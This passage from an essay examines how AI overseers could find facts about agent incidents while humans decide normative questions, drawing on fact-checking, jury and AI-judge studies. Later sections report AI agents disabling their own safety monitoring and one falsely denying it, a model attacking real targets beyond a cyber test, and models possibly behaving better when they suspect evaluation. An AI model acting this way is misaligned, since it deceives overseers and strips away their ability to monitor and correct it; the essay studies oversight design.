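Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the factual group's answers differed because the group lacked context. Someone asked whether an outfit shows a lot of skin, for example, might picture a party instead of an office. The researchers told a third group what the factual questions were for, such as deciding whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", but did not show them the rule. This group's answers also differed significantly from the verdicts of people who applied the rule. The added context made no significant difference to the factual answers for meals and dogs, but for comments it raised the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference.

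In *Study*, an MIT news report on the experiment, Zewe quotes the senior researcher, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who says people would label features differently "if they knew those features would be used for a judgment". But the third group knew their answers would be used for some kind of evaluation, and for meals and dogs they answered much like people who didn't know this. Seeing the rule and having to give the verdict oneself seems to matter more than knowing the answers will be used.

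The researchers suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong ruling could harm somebody, while a wrong factual answer only misdescribes the world. Under the inductive-risk formula, someone who thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation needs to be 67% confident to find a violation, rather than 50%. If they are 60% confident that a dog counts as large, they would call it large but wouldn't find a violation.

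Nobody tested this explanation, and it fits the results imperfectly. The gaps were larger for meals and dogs than for clothing and comments. If people were lenient because they feared harming someone, one would expect the reverse, since a ruling on clothing or comments condemns what a person wore or wrote. "Large" and "high in sugar" may leave more room for disagreement than "obscene" does.

The 60% in this example is uncertainty about whether "large" covers a dog of that size. Anyone can see the dog in the photo, so more evidence won't resolve it. If the overseer reported probabilities, as Jeffrey recommended for scientists, humans could set the threshold themselves, but that wouldn't settle what "large" means. The overseer would do better to estimate the dog's height and let a person decide how tall is too tall.

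People also interpret a rule in light of its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people about cases such as a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions. In one version, a blind customer brings a well-trained guide dog; in another, a customer brings a badly behaved monkey. Both the rule's wording and its purpose affected whether people thought the customer had broken it. If a fact-finder answers only "Was there a dog?", the reviewer learns nothing relevant to the rule's purpose, and applying the rule mechanically would count the guide dog as a violation but not the monkey.

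### Models trained on facts and models that read the rule

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained one set of image and text classifiers on the factual answers and another on people's verdicts. They compared both sets' predictions with people's verdicts on items the models had not seen. The models trained on factual answers were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people saw none.

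The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or throwing away 50 to 95% of the data. On the comments, replacing the small text model with a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the small model on verdicts improved it by 5.5%. But the comment results varied a lot between training runs, and not every difference there was significant.

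These classifiers, ResNet-50 and ALBERT, are much older and simpler than today's language models. They learned a fixed task from labels, whereas a current overseer can read the policy itself. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models. To repeat it, researchers would ask a model for the facts without giving it the rule, ask it separately for a verdict, and compare both with human verdicts.

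The most closely related work gives more support for asking models for the verdict directly. Nunes and colleagues asked 13 language models whether someone had broken a rule. The models weighed both the rule's wording and its purpose, much as people did. Four of them did so even on stories that the researchers wrote after the models' training had ended. Changing the instructions and the answer scale did not remove the effect. In *Not ready for the bench* (2025), by contrast, rewording the question could considerably change a model's interpretation of a legal text, and the models' answers matched human judgment only weakly to moderately. The results may differ because everyday rules about dogs and shoes are easier to interpret than legal texts.

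Content moderation is closer to an overseer's job, because it applies real policies to messy cases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Human annotators judged 2.7% of a random sample unsafe. Models that received only short descriptions of the forbidden categories flagged far more. Giving them the policy's reasons and detailed rules as well, including exceptions, roughly halved the number of posts they flagged. Even then, the annotators had judged only 31% of the posts GPT-5.6 flagged to be unsafe, compared with 55% for Gemini 3.5.

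When two of the models disagreed about whether a post was rude, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. So some of the leniency people show may consist of exceptions that a company could write down.

Some exceptions are much harder to write. Chance and Chang (2026) tested AI systems in *Policy Over Purpose* on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was hostile or reclaimed, for example as an expression of pride. Because every post contained a slur, its presence could not distinguish the two uses. None of the systems reliably agreed with the communities, and explicit definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Several of the models were old, including GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

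*PROBE* (2026) examined a question much like the server case, whether AI agents that use software tools had complied with a policy. Two of the researchers checked 208 instances and disagreed about only one. An AI judge agreed with them little more than chance would predict. For one policy rated critical, every violation it reported was false, and for another only 18% were real. Because the two researchers agreed almost perfectly, a vague policy is unlikely to explain the AI judge's errors.

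By contrast, *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judgments about human rights, found that most of its AI judges erred toward leniency. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them, while ChatGPT did the reverse. A company therefore needs to measure how harsh or lenient a particular model is under a particular policy before it can correct for the bias.

### What viewers saw in a police chase

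People's values influence what they take the facts to be, which is a reason against having them do the fact-finding too, even though they judge whole cases anyway. In 2001, police near Atlanta tried to stop Victor Harris for driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. He fled, and after about nine miles an officer, Timothy Scott, rammed his car. The crash paralyzed Harris, who sued.

In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the officer without sending the case to a jury. Eight justices thought that a video filmed from the police cars left no room for reasonable disagreement about the danger Harris had posed. They put it on the Court's website so the public could see for itself. Justice John Paul Stevens watched the same video and thought it supported Harris.

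Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans. Around 75% agreed that the danger justified ramming the car. Black viewers, liberals, and people with egalitarian values were more likely to disagree and side with Harris.

To see how these traits combine, the researchers used a statistical model to predict how imaginary viewers would answer. Ron is a rich, conservative white businessman from Arizona who respects authority and dislikes government interference in markets. Linda is a liberal Black woman from Pennsylvania with a modest income and egalitarian views.

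| Statement | People like Ron who agree | People like Linda who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 93% | 67% |
| Harris was more at fault than the police | 94% | 29% |
| The chase was not worth the danger | 24% | 77% |
| The danger justified ramming the car | 87% | 36% |

The two groups differ least on the most factual statement, the one about the risk, and most on fault, which is some support for separating the questions. But they still differ by 26 points on the risk, which the Supreme Court thought anyone could see. Part of that difference may be about how much risk counts as "great", so even this statement isn't purely factual.

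The viewers saw only a video and a short summary of undisputed facts. Jurors would also hear the lawyers and argue with one another, which might change some minds. Still, the study weakens the assumption that human fact-finders are neutral, and this is a reason to try machines. An AI overseer has no neighbors or political allies whose approval it could lose. It may have absorbed their views from its training text, but developers can show it the same chase many times, change only the driver's apparent race, and check whether its findings change. They can't do this with a juror, who would remember the earlier versions.

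Kahan and colleagues objected more to the Court's treating one view of the video as the only reasonable one than to the result in *Scott*. By doing so, the Court denied people like Linda the chance to persuade other jurors. An overseer that reports "a great risk of death" as a finding could have the same effect, because a reviewer who reads only the report would not learn that the point was disputable.

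### A reviewer who sees only the findings

During the argument in *Scott*, Justice Stephen Breyer told Harris's lawyer that he had sided with Harris after reading the lower court's opinion, but changed his mind when he watched the video. The opinion favored Harris by design, because courts at that stage of a lawsuit had to describe disputed facts in the way most favorable to him. Even so, an experienced judge reached one view from a written account and another from the video.

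Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the split directly, because the researchers applied the rule to the factual answers mechanically instead of having a person judge from them. Under the split, a human would read those answers and might be as lenient as the people who saw the photos. People who agree on the facts can still reach different verdicts. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people all agreed that one of two responses was more cautious and the other more direct, but they split two to five over which was better. However, they had read both responses in full. A direct test would give another group only the rule and the factual answers, and check whether its verdicts were closer to the mechanical ones or to those of people who saw everything.

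Many human institutions avoid settling the facts before applying a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that juries usually deliver a verdict without first reporting the facts they found, and that Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons. They consider it an open question whether people judge better when they settle the facts first, especially when the facts are ambiguous.

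In the server case, an overseer might report that other people were logged in, that the agent gave no warning, and that work was lost. Under the checklist policy, a reviewer with those three answers has nothing left to decide. But a reviewer who opened the log might notice that the disk was seconds from filling up and that a warning would have come too late. Nobody has time to read every log, so the company could have the overseer send the underlying evidence for close calls and for a random sample of other findings.

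## How reliable AI is at finding facts

Sending people the evidence for close calls helps only if the AI overseer can tell which calls are close and people do better than the overseer on them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested both conditions in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using a simple factual question, whether a sentence from a chatbot is true.

### Checking 1,918 sentences

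The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority answer counted as the truth.

The team built an AI fact-checker on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and explained what they showed before giving a rating. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common rating, and recorded the percentage of usable runs that gave that rating as the AI's confidence. This confidence matched the AI's actual accuracy fairly well.

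The researchers also recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Working alone with a web browser, these people were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence got five or six ratings on average, and taking the majority raised human accuracy to 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for the AI.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was instead less accurate than the human majority (60.5% against 71.3%). Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. In a later round, raters could also see the web pages and quotations the AI had found, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

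This is decent evidence for premise 2, that AI finds facts at least as well as people do, but the people it beat were mostly amateurs. Trained fact-checkers supplied the answer key, so the AI could not have outscored them however good it was. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

The two combined figures may be slightly too high. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they then scored. The round that produced the 91.3% figure was also open to people who had taken part before, and the researchers think practice may explain some of the gain.

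### When the overseer and the reviewer disagree

When a reviewer checks one of the AI's ratings and reaches the opposite answer, courts would ask which of them is better placed to decide. The DeepMind study reports the accuracy of both, so readers can work out how often each would be right.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the accuracy of the human majority. Every rating comes down to "accurate" or "inaccurate", so when the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the AI is right and the people are wrong with probability *a*(1 − *h*). The reverse happens with probability *h*(1 − *a*). The share of disagreements in which the AI is right is therefore

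*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

For all 1,918 sentences, this comes to

(0.877 × 0.194) / (0.877 × 0.194 + 0.806 × 0.123) = 0.170 / 0.269 = 0.63

For the 280 low-confidence sentences, it comes to

(0.605 × 0.287) / (0.605 × 0.287 + 0.713 × 0.395) = 0.174 / 0.455 = 0.38

The totals also imply how both sides did on the other 1,638 sentences.

| Sentences | AI accuracy | Human majority | AI right when they disagree |
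|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 63% |
| The 1,638 where the AI was more confident | about 92% | about 82% | 72% |
| The 280 where it was least confident | 60.5% | 71.3% | 38% |

No single standard of review suits both groups of sentences. Accuracy would be 87.7% if the AI's answer always stood, and 80.6% if people decided every sentence afresh, as in de novo review. If people decided only the 280 sentences afresh, accuracy would be 89.3%, a gain of about 30 correct answers over always accepting the AI's. Fresh review of the other 1,638 would lose about 166 correct answers.

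Clear-error review falls somewhere between these extremes. People may be right more often than usual when they feel sure that a finding is wrong. The raters recorded how confident they were, but the analysis left those answers out, so the study doesn't show how well clear-error review would have worked.

The 63% also depends on who the reviewer is. Against one untrained person instead of a majority, the AI would be right in 70% of disagreements. An appendix to the study gives the majority vote's accuracy as 84.7% rather than 80.6%, which would lower the 63% to 56%. Under the formula, the more accurate side is right in more than half of disagreements, so both changes still favor deferring to the AI, though only slightly at 56%.

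All of this relies on a confidence figure that came from running the AI 50 times. If an overseer investigates only once and states every finding with equal certainty, its reviewers can't tell the strong findings from the weak ones.

### If both make the same mistakes

The calculation assumed independent errors, but some sentences are probably hard for everyone. If errors were independent, the AI and the human majority would both be wrong on about 2.4% of sentences (12.3% × 19.4%). Suppose they are both wrong on 8% instead. Then only the AI is wrong on 4.3% (12.3 − 8), and only the human majority is wrong on 11.4% (19.4 − 8). The AI would be right in 11.4 / (11.4 + 4.3), or 73%, of their disagreements.

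Errors that AI and people share strengthen the case for deferring to the more accurate of the two when they disagree. On the 280 sentences, where people are more accurate, shared errors would strengthen the case for fresh review.

Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. With independent errors, the two sides would agree on 73% of sentences and be wrong on about 3% of those. With *c* at 0.08, they would agree on 84% and be wrong on more than 9% of those. A reviewer who checks the overseer's finding and reaches the same answer therefore provides much weaker confirmation than it seems.

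The study allows a partial check of whether people and the AI make errors on the same sentences. On the 280 sentences, unassisted individuals were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. (The 71.3% matches the majority vote's accuracy by coincidence.) These figures imply that the AI was right in 42% of its disagreements with one person, compared with 43% if their errors were independent. People's errors and this AI's seem to overlap only slightly more than they would by chance, at least on difficult sentences.

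### Evidence without the conclusion

Under the split, the overseer hands people its findings. The DeepMind study suggests that this is often the wrong thing to hand them.

In the second round of experiments, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups. One worked unassisted, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work. Individuals without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 difficult sentences. Those who saw the AI's search results and chosen quotations, but not its reasoning or rating, were right on 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement among the nine assisted groups.

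Showing raters the AI's reasoning and rating as well had two effects that roughly canceled out. When the AI was right, these raters were right about 85% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone, who were right 61.5% of the time. The researchers call this over-reliance. Showing the rating with a confidence figure but no reasoning also caused it. Showing only the rating produced a smaller drop in accuracy, which may have been due to chance.

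When raters saw only the evidence, they were right 79.3% of the time if the AI was right and 64% of the time if it was wrong. The lower figure was no worse than their accuracy when working alone. The quotations may still have been useful on sentences where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Obvious remedies for over-reliance did little. The researchers had already told raters in several places that the AI's work could be misleading. Offering some raters double pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't stop the over-reliance. Another group read two opposing AI write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These raters didn't over-rely on either write-up, but they didn't benefit from them and may have ignored them because there was so much text.

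In the server case, the reviewer should probably see the log lines about the notice before, or instead of, the statement that "the agent did not read it". Every kind of help made raters slower, and evidence slowed them more than most other kinds, which is another reason to keep evidence for close calls.

The benefit also faded with practice. By the third round, unassisted individual raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the difficult ones. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's rating and confidence, scored 70% on the difficult sentences, significantly below the unassisted raters.

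People who review an overseer's reports every day would resemble these practiced raters more than the beginners. For the findings they most need to check, giving them the usual full AI report, with a conclusion and a confidence level, might be worse than giving them no report. But the people improved during the study while the AI stayed the same, so a company that upgrades its overseer twice a year would have to keep measuring which findings people should decide and what they should see.

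### Five findings in a row

A verdict on an incident usually needs more than one fact. To conclude that the agent restarted the server carelessly, a reviewer might rely on five findings: that other people were logged in, that the notice reached the terminal, that the agent read it, that the agent sent no warning, and that the restart caused the loss of work. If each finding is right with probability 0.877 and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

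0.877 × 0.877 × 0.877 × 0.877 × 0.877 = 0.877⁵ = 0.52

An overseer that is right seven times out of eight on single findings would get all five findings in a set right only about half the time. To get all five right 90% of the time, it would need to be about 98% accurate on each.

People working alone would do worse, since at 75.1% accuracy per finding they would get all five right only 24% of the time. Compounding errors are therefore no reason to prefer human fact-finders, but they make accuracy on single findings an unreliable guide to the accuracy of whole reports.

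Real findings vary in difficulty and can depend on one another. A log shows almost beyond doubt who was logged in, while a finding such as "the agent read it" may be little better than a guess. If one misread timestamp causes several errors, those errors will tend to occur in the same report, so more reports will be entirely correct than the calculation suggests. A wrong finding can also leave the verdict unchanged, for example if other evidence already makes the agent's carelessness clear. A developer could measure these effects by staging incidents and scoring both the complete reports and each finding in them.

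### What fact-checking leaves out

The sentences in the DeepMind study were about public matters, such as whether phosphorus feeds algae. Many people had written about these matters, mostly without knowing that an AI would use their pages as evidence. An overseer investigating an incident, however, may have only an incomplete log and the agent's own account of its thinking.

The scoring rules also removed two of the hardest parts of an investigation. Raters could mark a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", and the researchers counted both as "inaccurate". This is reasonable for a chatbot, since its users shouldn't rely on a claim that nobody can support. In an investigation, the same rule would treat missing evidence as proof that a claim is wrong. If the log doesn't record whether the notice reached the model, the claim that the agent read it is unsupported, but it could still be true.

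Disputes are even harder to treat this way. If one user says a warning appeared and another says it didn't, the fact-finder's job is to decide who is right. Calling the warning "disputed" and moving on would in effect always favor the user who says it didn't appear.

An investigation may also involve people or agents who want the overseer to get the answer wrong. Two projects have built tests for this. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) presents models with false evidence that an automated process has refined to look credible. *WOLF* (2025) has models play Werewolf, a party game in which some players lie about their hidden roles, and records who deceives whom. Its hypothesis is that models improve faster at deceiving than at detecting deception. If that is right, an overseer would tend to fall behind agents of its own generation, and a good score on honest evidence would be a poor guide to how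 well it handles a planted log entry.

### Whether fact-finding takes social skills

Some legal scholars conclude that AI could never find facts as a human judge does, because the work depends on social skills. A judge has to question witnesses, adapt to their answers, notice how they speak and behave, and weigh all of this against experience of how people live. On this view, a language model handles words without understanding them, and it cannot grasp what a witness's hesitation means because it has never been afraid or ashamed. AI might sort and search the documents in a case, but it could not judge for itself whether their contents are believable. They conclude that a better model wouldn't help, because AI differs from a human judge in kind.

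This view already looks too pessimistic for documents. The DeepMind fact-checker compared sources to judge whether claims were true, and was more accurate than most of the people tested. Its score didn't depend on whether it understood the sources in some deeper sense.

The argument seems stronger on witnesses, but it assumes, on poor evidence, that shared human experience makes people good at judging honesty. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, note that people, including professionals, often do no better than chance at spotting lies. In their meta-analysis of 3,653 computer models that classified statements as true or false from the words alone, average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

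That is a modest success for machines. Large language models did no better than older statistical methods, and the authors suspect a ceiling of 70 to 75% because careful human coding of statements reaches about the same level. The data also differ greatly from courtroom evidence. About 42% of the reports examined fake reviews, and only 12% used statements that could be fully verified. Accuracy fell when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one it had learned from. For offline experiments, such as laboratory studies and face-to-face interviews, the analysis predicts only 62% accuracy, with a margin of error that includes chance.

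A reviewer can have good reason to defer to a finding that is still too unreliable to act on. The formula for disagreements implies that a reviewer who does no better than a coin toss should defer to a lie detector that is right 74% of the time, since the detector will be right in 74% of their disagreements. But about one in four of its findings will still be wrong, so the managers in the earlier example, who needed 80% confidence before withdrawing an agent, shouldn't act on them even though they have nothing better.

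The part of the argument about questioning is stronger. According to Loconte and colleagues, interviews designed to make lying mentally harder allow about 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for standard interviews. So an investigator's choice of questions can matter as much as the analysis of the answers. Neither their meta-analysis nor the DeepMind study tested whether an AI can question a reluctant witness and follow up on an evasive answer. But people can write down and teach good interviewing technique, so machines could probably learn it eventually.

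The argument that judging honesty requires shared experience is much weaker when an overseer is investigating coding agents. An agent has no face to read and no childhood in common with a human reviewer. If judging honesty did require having lived as the witness has, humans would be as badly placed as machines to judge an AI.

### What an agent knew

The most important finding in the server case is whether the agent knew about the other users. Accuracy scores support this finding least, because Jain and colleagues scored their AI against an answer key, and no answer key exists for what a model believed.

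A wrong finding about what an AI knew leads to the wrong remedy, because developers sort failures by what the AI knew. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's categories in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They call a failure misalignment if the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, and a mistake if the AI doesn't realize that its action will cause harm. An agent that burns out a power line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance has made a mistake. The main remedy for mistakes is ordinary engineering, such as more testing. For misalignment, they would retrain the model and also treat it like an employee who might be working against the company.

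Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they use "know" in a very broad sense. It covers a bias that the model learned as a kind of instinct, and even a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good and that its developers are wrong. By that definition, such a model could knowingly cause harm. An overseer that used the word in its everyday sense would classify the same model differently on the same evidence.

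A recent incident shows that agreeing on what happened may settle little. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

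Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in a simulation to examine whether the model knew that these people were real. In its written reasoning, the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people were part of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

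The model's written reasoning suggests that it made a careless mistake about where it was, while its direct answers suggest that it knew. Or it may have had no settled belief and produced whichever conclusion suited the task. People sometimes reason this way too, but courts have had centuries to work out what counts as proof of what a person knew.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. This is sensible because it lets evaluators respond to what the model did without first settling what it believed. Which excuses to accept is a normative question, so under the split people should decide it.

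OpenAI described a similar difficulty in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. The conduct is easy to establish, because the monitor was gone and the denial was false, but the explanation is harder to establish, even though OpenAI had full access to its own systems. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade oversight.

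Whether the denial was a lie depends on what the agent believed at the time. The agent had removed the monitor while copying code from another project, so it may have lost track of what it had changed. A log can support the finding that the agent's statement was false, but the finding that it lied also requires evidence of what it believed.

Researchers have tried to detect lies by AI models with probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether it is saying something it believes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight existing probes and found that each failed at least one of three new tests. Role-play was a particular problem. When a model plays a conspiracy theorist who calls climate change a hoax, a useful probe should still register that the model itself takes the claim to be false. Many probes didn't, and some tracked features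 that merely tend to accompany truth.

A deception detector that works well on a model told to lie may not work as well on other models. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) cites work by Cooney and colleagues, who found that several kinds of detector performed substantially worse on models that had learned deception through training. An overseer would mostly need the detector for agents that nobody had told to lie.

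Until such methods improve, the overseer can break a question about knowledge into smaller ones that it can answer. In the server case, it could report whether the notice was in the text the model received, and whether the agent's later reasoning mentioned other users. It could also replay the incident 100 times with the notice and 100 times without it. If the agent restarted the server 90 times without the notice and 30 times with it, the notice clearly influenced what it did. If the agent restarted the server 90 times in both cases, it either missed the notice or disregarded it, and its written reasoning might help show which. People would then have to decide which of these results count as knowing.

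An agent's state of mind is in one respect easier to investigate than a person's, because investigators can rerun the agent's situation many times. However, the agent may behave differently if it suspects a replay. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the reconstructed test, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained, or more aware that someone was evaluating them.

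## Whether normative questions belong to humans

Which replay results count as "knowing" is a normative question, and under premise 3, humans decide such questions. The reason might be that humans judge norms better than machines do, which is a claim about competence, or that humans have a right to decide regardless of who judges better, which is a claim about legitimacy. If a model judged norms better than humans do, only the claim about competence would be refuted.

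*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that a medical ethicist trained on sample cases. For each case, the ethicist rated how strongly each of four duties, such as respect for a patient's autonomy, bore on each possible response, and marked the right response. The program could then predict that ethicist's advice on new cases. But it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and ethicists disagree even about general principles. Even if its predictions were accurate, a hospital that relied on it would be applying one person's ethics to every patient.

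Normative work consists of making a norm (agents must take reasonable care before restarting a shared server), interpreting it (reasonable care includes giving a warning), and applying it (this agent's warning came too late). Good reasons for having humans make norms may not justify having them apply every norm.

### A war-crimes appeal

Some of the best evidence on competence comes from repeating experiments on judges with AI models. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. The case closely followed a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution also had to prove that he had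 specifically directed his support toward the crimes.

Some participants received a precedent that made such proof unnecessary, which favored affirming the conviction, and others received one that required it, which favored reversal. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later helped run a reconciliation commission, or one who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experimenters considered his remorse legally irrelevant.

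GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction, calculated from the rates and differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent favors | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Affirming | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Remorseful | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unrepentant | Affirming | 96% | 100% | 92% |
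| Unrepentant | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Changing the precedent shifted GPT-4o's decisions by 22 percentage points, while changing the defendant shifted them by only 6, which could be due to chance. The judges, by contrast, affirmed the conviction 56% of the time when the defendant was remorseful and 93% of the time when he was unrepentant, and precedent made no significant difference to their decisions.

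Saying that GPT-4o followed the law oversimplifies the results. It affirmed about three quarters of the convictions that precedent favored reversing, perhaps because it had learned from its training text that appeal courts usually affirm. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it. Oddly, the judges affirmed the remorseful man's conviction more often when precedent favored him, but with 31 judges spread over four versions, a few unusual votes could produce that result.

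Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like a judge. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it. They also told it to adopt legal realism, the view that judges respond to morality and consequences as well as rules. It still affirmed, using moral and policy arguments to defend the rule it was already following. In 12 of 14 reruns with other models or settings, the results were closer to the students' decisions than to the judges'.

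### A car crash in Kansas or Nebraska

Because federal judges rarely handle war crimes, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment with a more ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 American federal judges. A driver injures his friend in a crash, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000. The crash happened in one of these states while both people lived in the other. The driver has since moved to Wyoming or South Dakota, so the case is heard there, and the judge must choose between Kansas and Nebraska law.

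Wyoming has a plain rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic.

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each of eight versions. The judges gave it 52% of the time, and sympathy had no significant effect on either. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while six other models ranged from 50% to 92%. GPT-4.1, one of the two at 50%, always chose the law of the shared home state, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. It would have scored 100% on a test that covered only South Dakota law.

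The 52% figure understates how well the judges did. They followed Wyoming's rule in 10 of 13 cases (77%) and the expected reading of South Dakota's standard in 22 of 48 (46%). Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer, because the legal materials allow a court to weigh several other connections to a state. If they are right, some of the 26 supposed errors were legitimate judgments, and the fairest comparison uses only the 13 judges in the Wyoming cases.

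Even so, the result fits poorly with the split. An earlier judge had already found the facts, so the remaining task was to decide which law governed and apply it. Under Premise 3, that work belongs to humans, but GPT-5 did it more consistently than they did. If humans should keep normative questions because they are better at them, the case for having them apply clear rules to settled facts is weak.

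### Can ignoring the rule be good judging?

Posner and Saran reply that departing from a rule can be a strength. It lets human judges avoid morally or socially bad results, which may help keep the public's confidence in the law. They also argue that if following precedent made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, it would make law students better judges too. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that Posner asked the audience at an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

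The comparison with students proves less than it seems to because the experiment measured only how they decided one appeal. Students could be better than judges at following a precedent on paper and still be much worse at running a trial or noticing that a rule has stopped making sense.

The judges' written explanations in the car case also suggest that many departures had little to do with justice. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions that went against the expected answer, the judges made the same mistake. They wrote that the two people lived in different states, but the legally relevant fact is where they lived at the time of the accident. Only one of the 26 explanations mentioned the difference the cap would make. In two of the three Wyoming departures, however, the judges openly invoked a public policy exception to escape the cap. Judges may also not write down everything that influences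 them. Overall, they applied the cap in 31% of cases, while the expected answer called for it in 46%. Dislike of the cap could explain that gap, though the sample is too small to establish it.

In the war-crimes case, a departure out of sympathy is harder to defend. The judges were deciding what the prosecution must prove, not choosing a sentence, where remorse might reasonably count. The same rule would apply to the next defendant, who might have no remorse.

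Judges' departures from the law can also do harm. Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). The law allowed judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. The study found that an algorithm could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. Posner and Saran suggest that softening a statute in this way may be a normal and even healthy part of a legal system. But in this case it may have kept people in jail who could safely have been released.

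The best support for their reply is Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals across about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to be just. This is in tension with Nunes and colleagues' finding that models weigh a rule's purpose much as people do. The results may differ because a rule's purpose helps someone interpret it, while justice can be a reason to set it aside. The three models tested are also well behind today's best.

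If the finding holds for current models, an AI overseer could apply a restart policy reliably and still condemn an agent for skipping the required warning in order to save a failing disk. A company would then want a person to review verdicts that seem harsh, which is much less work than applying the policy every time.

Competence is an even less useful guide when people disagree about the norm itself. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test of five AI systems on the old question of whether a company should break a contract when it gets a more profitable offer and can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Neither could be shown to be more accurate, so a firm choosing one of them as its adviser would also be choosing a view of what promises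 are for. *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024) similarly argues that using AI in constitutional interpretation moves normative judgments to another stage of the process without removing any.

### Advice that people like

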